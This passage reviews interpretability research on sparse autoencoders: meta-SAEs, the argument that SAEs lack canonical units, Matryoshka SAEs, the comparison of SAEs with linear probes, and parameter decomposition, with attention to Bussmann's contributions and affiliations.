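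The best-known example is a latent that fires on references to Albert Einstein. The meta-SAE broke it down into meta-latents for science, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. It broke down a latent for rugby into sports, Ireland and words starting with R, and one for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

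Bussmann and his coauthors thought sparsity explained these combinations, much as it explains feature absorption. Physics and Germany nearly always come up alongside Einstein, so an SAE that includes them in its Einstein latent doesn't need to activate several other latents.

Leask and colleagues found that the meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions. Its breakdowns therefore left out almost half of the variance, which may include what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists.

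To test whether the breakdowns made sense, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of the latents and meta-latents. They then showed it the descriptions of the meta-latents in one latent and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The test was fairly forgiving, because the four wrong options were random. GPT-4o-mini had also based its description of each meta-latent on the latents that contained it, including the one it later had to identify.

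In the August post, the researchers tried to edit what GPT-2 Small associates with Tokyo. Replacing the Tokyo latent with the Paris latent changed the country, language, continent and currency together, so the model favored France, French, Europe and the euro. The researchers then removed three of Tokyo's meta-latents and added one connected with Romance languages. The model switched to French and the euro but still placed Tokyo in Japan and Asia.

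Meta-latents therefore allowed finer edits than whole latents, at least in this experiment. But some margins were small. The researchers tried only three cities and could not produce every combination they wanted. One edit moved Tokyo to France using a meta-latent for words containing "us", which they found hard to explain.

Many meta-latents closely resembled latents in an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-latents with the most similar ordinary ones and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. This supports the idea that latents in larger SAEs are combinations of latents in smaller ones, but it also means that researchers who already have a small SAE may not need a meta-SAE.

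### The claim about canonical units

The ICLR paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, combined stitching and meta-SAEs in one argument. Some researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find the true list of concepts in a model. Leask and colleagues call such a list canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no item can be split into smaller ones).

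Stitching showed that small SAEs are incomplete, and meta-SAEs showed that many latents in a large SAE are not atomic. Making the dictionary bigger fixes the first problem but worsens the second, so Bussmann and his co-authors concluded that no single size is likely to give a canonical list. They did not know whether such a list exists, and suggested that anyone looking for one should try other methods.

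They advised everyone else to try several sizes and use whichever works best for the task. In their own tests of how well the single best latent in each SAE could predict facts about a text, such as its language or whether a review was positive, the best size varied across the eight datasets. In a separate test of removing one concept without disturbing others, larger SAEs generally did worse, though not at every step.

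All of this evidence came from two fairly small language models, and every SAE was smaller than the largest ones other researchers had trained. Leask and Al Moubayed presented the paper at ICLR in April 2025, according to AI Forensics' *SAEs*.

A commenter on the August post objected that a small meta-SAE might find shared parts even in an ideal SAE, by ignoring rare details. If so, being able to decompose a latent would not prove that anything was wrong with it. One of the authors replied that the latents of an ideal SAE would have no structure in common, so a meta-SAE would find nothing, but was not sure that such an SAE was possible or even desirable. The argument depends heavily on what "atomic" means. A researcher who wants to know when a model is thinking about Einstein may find one Einstein latent more useful than six general ones.

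Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, challenged the pessimism about uniqueness. They trained SAEs several times on the same data from different random starting points, matched the latents between runs and averaged their cosine similarities. TopK SAEs scored about 0.80 on language model activations, which they took as evidence that training can produce consistent results. They also argued mathematically that if no two different sets of *k* latents can produce the same activation, every run with enough data and perfect reconstruction must find the same latents, apart from their order and scale.

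Real SAEs do not reconstruct perfectly, and other results are less encouraging. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that different runs of an SAE with about 131,000 latents on Meta's Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents. An average similarity and a percentage of shared latents are not directly comparable, so both findings could be right. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) offers a possible middle ground, in which different runs can find the same regions of activation space but divide them into different latents.

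None of this shows that latents are atomic, because every run could learn the same "blue square" latent, which would still combine blue and square. Leask and colleagues' evidence was mainly about completeness and atomicity, and they do not appear to have published a reply to Song and colleagues.

In an online comment, Bussmann suggested making latents more atomic by training an SAE and a meta-SAE against each other, so that the SAE would learn directions that the meta-SAE could not easily decompose. Levinson (2026) tried this kind of training on GPT-2 Large in *MetaSAEs*, adding a penalty for every latent that the meta-SAE reconstructed well.

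The gains were modest. The correlation between latents' firing fell by 7.5%, and an automated interpretability score rose from 0.230 to 0.248 on a scale from −1 to 1, but reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. In one case, an ordinary SAE had a single latent for the word "too", while the new one had separate latents for "too hot" and "me too". When Levinson made the penalty stronger, reconstruction got much worse and the latents became more correlated, probably because some of them are related.

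## Matryoshka sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition, 2024 to 2026

By late 2024, Bussmann's results had shown that a small SAE dictionary misses concepts, while a large one damages the general ones. Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, are designed to learn both general and specific concepts in the same dictionary.

### Two versions of the same idea

Noa Nabeshima published the idea first, in the December 2024 post *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Nabeshima, 2024). Bussmann commented that he had been working on something very similar and would publish it the following week. Nabeshima had tested the method on a very small language model, and Bussmann could already confirm that it dramatically reduced feature absorption on Gemma 2 2B. He offered to collaborate, or at least to coordinate to avoid duplicating work. Nabeshima suggested a call.

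The promised post was *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024). The two projects developed independently but had the same name because both borrowed from Matryoshka representation learning, an earlier technique that trains the first part of a vector to be useful without the rest. Bussmann wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the post. Leask took part in early discussions, and Nanda mentored the project and advised on the experiments.

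Adam Karvonen, who had helped run the benchmarks for Bussmann's post, joined Bussmann, Nabeshima and Nanda for the ICML 2025 paper. Bussmann and Nabeshima are joint first authors, and a coin flip decided the order of their names.

### How nesting discourages absorption

A Matryoshka SAE has one encoder and one decoder, like any other SAE, but its latents have a fixed order. Training asks for several reconstructions of each activation, and each one may use only the first *m* latents:

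$$\hat{a}_m = W_{\text{dec},\,1:m}\, f_{1:m} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The loss adds up the errors of all these reconstructions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert a - \hat{a}_m \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of nested dictionary sizes, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is the usual extra term that keeps latents from going dead. The earliest latents are used in every reconstruction, while the last are used only in the one from the largest dictionary, so the earliest reduce the loss most by representing common concepts.

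Nabeshima gives the example of one latent for female words and another for the name "Lily". Suppose the activation for "Lily" is the sum of two perpendicular vectors of length 1, one for "female" and one for the name itself. The female latent is in the small dictionary, and the Lily latent is only in the full one.

With absorption, the female latent stays off and the Lily latent supplies both directions. The small dictionary then has no active latents, and its squared error is 2. Without absorption, the female latent fires and the Lily latent adds only the direction specific to the name. The small dictionary's squared error then falls to 1. The full dictionary reconstructs the activation perfectly in both cases.

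An ordinary SAE's loss measures reconstruction error only for the full dictionary. Both solutions have zero error, so the loss favors absorption because it uses one fewer latent. In the nested version, absorption still uses one fewer latent but adds one unit of error.

This protection is weak or absent when the female latent and the Lily latent are next to each other in the order, because few or no reconstructions then include the first without the second. A commenter on Nabeshima's post also pointed out that the SAE might learn the specific concept first if its activations were much stronger, and then merge the general one into it.

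In the same thread, the commenter also found a subtler problem. They made artificial data with one general feature and two specific ones. Each specific feature appeared in 40% of the cases where the general feature did. A single latent trained on this data learned the general feature plus weaker versions of the two specific ones, and so did the inner dictionary of a Matryoshka SAE. Training favors this mixture because it has a lower error. If every feature has length 1, a latent that outputs only the general feature leaves an average squared error of 0.8 when that feature is present. Adding 0.4 of each specific feature lowers the average to 0.48.

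The commenter concluded that people should not expect Matryoshka SAEs to remove absorption completely. Nabeshima replied that it might not be so inappropriate for a general latent to lean towards its most common cases, and that nobody had a good answer for how SAEs should behave in such situations.

### Results on TinyStories and Gemma

Nabeshima's four-layer language model was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. One latent in an SAE with 300 latents fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names. The closest equivalent in an SAE with 1,000 latents often did not fire on "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own latents.

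Nabeshima then trained an ordinary SAE and a Matryoshka SAE with about 25,000 latents each. The Matryoshka SAE had a latent whose activity correlated at 0.98 with the original female-words latent, while the best match in the ordinary SAE fired only on variants of "she". Some latents in the Matryoshka SAE still seemed to have holes, but fewer than in the ordinary SAE. The Matryoshka SAE was worse at reconstruction, often doing about as well as an ordinary SAE 0.4 times its size.

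The two versions differed in how they chose the nested sizes. Nabeshima drew ten random sizes for each batch, always including the full dictionary. Bussmann fixed five sizes in advance and used BatchTopK to select the active latents. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) used the fixed version for Gemma 2 2B because it scored slightly better. The nested sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. They trained on layer 12 activations from 500 million tokens.

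To measure absorption, they first trained simple classifiers on the raw activations to find the direction for each initial letter. They then counted how often absorption kept the matching latent from firing on a word with that letter. At an L0 of 40, the comparison with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE came out as follows:

| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
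| Latents needed per initial letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance in activations explained | 70% | 72% |

Losing two percentage points of explained variance is minor compared with a tenfold drop in absorption. Some loss was inevitable, because absorption lets an SAE reconstruct more with fewer latents. At higher L0, Gemma also predicted text about equally well from either SAE's reconstructions.

Initial letters are unusually clear-cut concepts, so the other tests matter. In one, the researchers trained a classifier on data in which a profession such as nursing always went with one gender, then removed the latents for gender to see whether the classifier could still recognise the profession. In another, they removed the latents for one concept and checked whether classifiers for other concepts still worked. The Matryoshka SAE beat all six other SAE designs on both tests. On almost every measure, it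 also held steady or improved as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while the other designs often got worse.

The method left some shared structure in place. Meta-SAEs, the tool from Bussmann's summer project, explained 42% of the variance in the decoder directions of a Matryoshka SAE, compared with 55% for an ordinary one. The Matryoshka SAE's latents were about as interpretable as BatchTopK's when rated by GPT-4o-mini, but Bussmann and colleagues did not test this with people. On models that play chess and Othello, the Matryoshka design had no clear advantage and did slightly worse at high L0. Training took about 50% longer.

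The researchers could also move between the two designs by changing the loss. Giving the smaller dictionaries less weight, or using three nested dictionaries instead of five, improved Gemma's predictions but brought back some absorption. Using ten dictionaries reduced absorption slightly more than using five, but made the predictions and the interpretability scores much worse.

### Later use and tests

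Google DeepMind adopted the method for Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of SAEs and related tools for every layer of its Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. The collection was released in December 2025, a year after the two original posts. Google DeepMind says on its *Gemma Scope* page that "state-of-the-art Matryoshka training" helps the SAEs detect more useful concepts. Nanda leads the team behind the release, so this endorsement is not entirely independent.

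In 2026, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested both of Bussmann's methods on their artificial data, where they knew the true features. They scored each latent as a detector for its best-matching feature using F1, which penalises both false alarms and missed cases and equals 1 for a perfect detector. Matryoshka SAEs scored highest, peaking at about 0.88, despite poor reconstruction. Their latents' directions were also closest to those of the true features. Their performance dropped at low L0, apparently because many latents had died.

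BatchTopK and JumpReLU did about equally well in this test, which fits the mixed results Bussmann had found on Gemma. Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (*Mind the Tail*, 2026) compared BatchTopK with TopK on an image model and found no difference in reconstruction error, whether *k* was 16 or 32. BatchTopK left fewer latents dead (191 against 472 when *k* was 32), but the researchers chose TopK for their main experiments because they preferred its overall balance across their measures.

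All their SAEs used Matryoshka training, and they used them to choose images for training a classifier. The method favored images with concepts that the images already chosen covered poorly. A classifier trained on the tenth of a bird dataset they selected reached 42.9% accuracy, compared with 39.7% for the best competing method and 35.6% for random selection. Because they did not train an SAE without nesting, the gain can't be credited to the Matryoshka design in particular.

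### The case against SAEs

While Bussmann was improving SAEs, other researchers were finding that simpler tools often did the same jobs better. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported that they had tried using SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts that differed from the training examples. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activations. Partly because of this, the team decided to make fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

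Nanda also co-wrote *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the same ICML conference as the Matryoshka paper. Classifiers built on SAE latents did not consistently beat simple baselines, even under difficult conditions where the researchers had expected SAEs to help. SAEs initially looked promising for finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but simpler methods gave similar results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes this as a repeated pattern, in which an apparent advantage disappeared once the researchers worked hard enough on the alternative.

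They also warned that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to practical usefulness. This is a bigger problem for BatchTopK, which was originally justified by its reconstruction and next-token prediction results, than for Matryoshka SAEs, which gave up some reconstruction accuracy to get better latents. But Bussmann and colleagues mostly compared Matryoshka SAEs with other SAEs, and beating all six of them does not rule out that a simpler method might do better. On Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, linear probes scored 0.974, while the best SAE scored about 0.88.

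That comparison favors the probes, because they were trained on labelled examples of each feature and the SAEs were trained without labels. Unlike probes, SAEs can find concepts that nobody was looking for, which is a good reason to keep using them even if they are worse detectors. Kantamneni and colleagues did not rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso draw a more hopeful conclusion from their results. SAEs made mistakes even on artificial data built from simple directions, so at least part of the fault lies in their design and training, which the two researchers see as an argument for better designs. Some people blame the failures of SAEs on language models, which may not represent concepts as simple directions at all, and better designs may run into that problem next. SAEs also have much room for improvement on artificial data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse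 Autoencoders*, another test on such data, three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, even though they explained about 71% of the variance.

Nanda's team continued some work on SAEs after its negative results, releasing Gemma Scope 2 nine months later. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* (2025) acknowledges that fundamental research on such tools is a lower priority.

### Parameter decomposition

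Bussmann's next known paper takes apart a network's weights instead of its activations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, published on 5 May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that SAEs and similar methods describe the results of a network's computations without explaining how its weights produce them. Their alternative is adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), which splits each weight matrix into a sum of very simple matrices:

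$$W^l = \sum_c u_c^l \left(v_c^l\right)^{\top} + \Delta^l$$

Each term in the sum is a rank-one matrix, the product of two vectors. It responds to one direction in its input and produces output along one direction. The remainder $\Delta^l$ is whatever the parts leave out, and training keeps it small.

The aim is to need as few parts as possible for any one input. A second network estimates how important each part is at each token, from 0 (removable) to 1 (essential). VPD then checks these estimates by weakening or removing the parts rated unimportant and comparing the model's predictions with the original ones.

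Removing all of these parts together could miss some that matter, because their effects can cancel out. If one part adds 5 to a value and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only the first lowers the value by 5. VPD therefore tries removing random combinations of parts and also searches for the combination whose removal does the most damage. This search is the "adversarial" step and the main difference from the group's previous method.

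In theory, this requirement should also prevent feature splitting. An SAE can have separate latents for Monday and Tuesday and keep the Tuesday latent off when the word is "Monday". Parts of a weight matrix have no such mechanism. If a Tuesday part responded to weekdays in general, it would also act on "Monday" whenever it was left in place, and the model's predictions would change.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Many of the parts were interpretable, including some in the attention layers, which move information between tokens. Earlier methods had struggled to decompose these layers. Editing a single part changed which emoticons the model predicted.

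Bussmann compared VPD with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. According to the paper's contributions statement, he trained the transcoders, compared how well the methods reproduced the model's behavior, and analysed feature splitting. He also drafted the sections on both analyses. VPD balanced sparsity and accuracy better than transcoders trained in the standard way, and showed less feature splitting. The paper does not mark him as a core contributor, and the statement credits others with designing VPD.

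The decomposition is still fragile, because removing parts that VPD classed as unimportant can change the model's output drastically. When the search for damaging combinations ran for 20 steps, the model's predictions diverged from the original by 0.83, where 0 means identical. After 320 steps, they diverged by 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues don't expect complete robustness but think much more is achievable. The model is also tiny by 2026 standards, and they list scaling up as future work.

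### Affiliations since late 2024

Bussmann did the first Matryoshka work during the extension phase of MATS 6.0, with funding from AI Safety Support. The ICML paper lists a personal email address for him. Its acknowledgments include Lightspeed Grants, which had turned him down in 2023. The Lightspeed money probably came through Nabeshima, who thanked the same funder in the original post. MATS lists Bussmann and Karvonen as its fellows on the paper.

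Goodfire, an interpretability company, produced the 2026 paper with MATS. Lee Sharkey, whose MATS stream had been involved in the meta-SAE project, was by then at Goodfire and managed the work. The MATS website lists three of the eight authors as fellows: Bussmann, Nathan Hu and Michael Ivanitskiy. The contributions statement lists Sharkey as their main contact. Bussmann therefore seems to have worked on the project through MATS, with Sharkey as his mentor, not as a Goodfire employee. Neither source gives his start date or indicates whether he stayed on, so his latest known role dates from May 2026.
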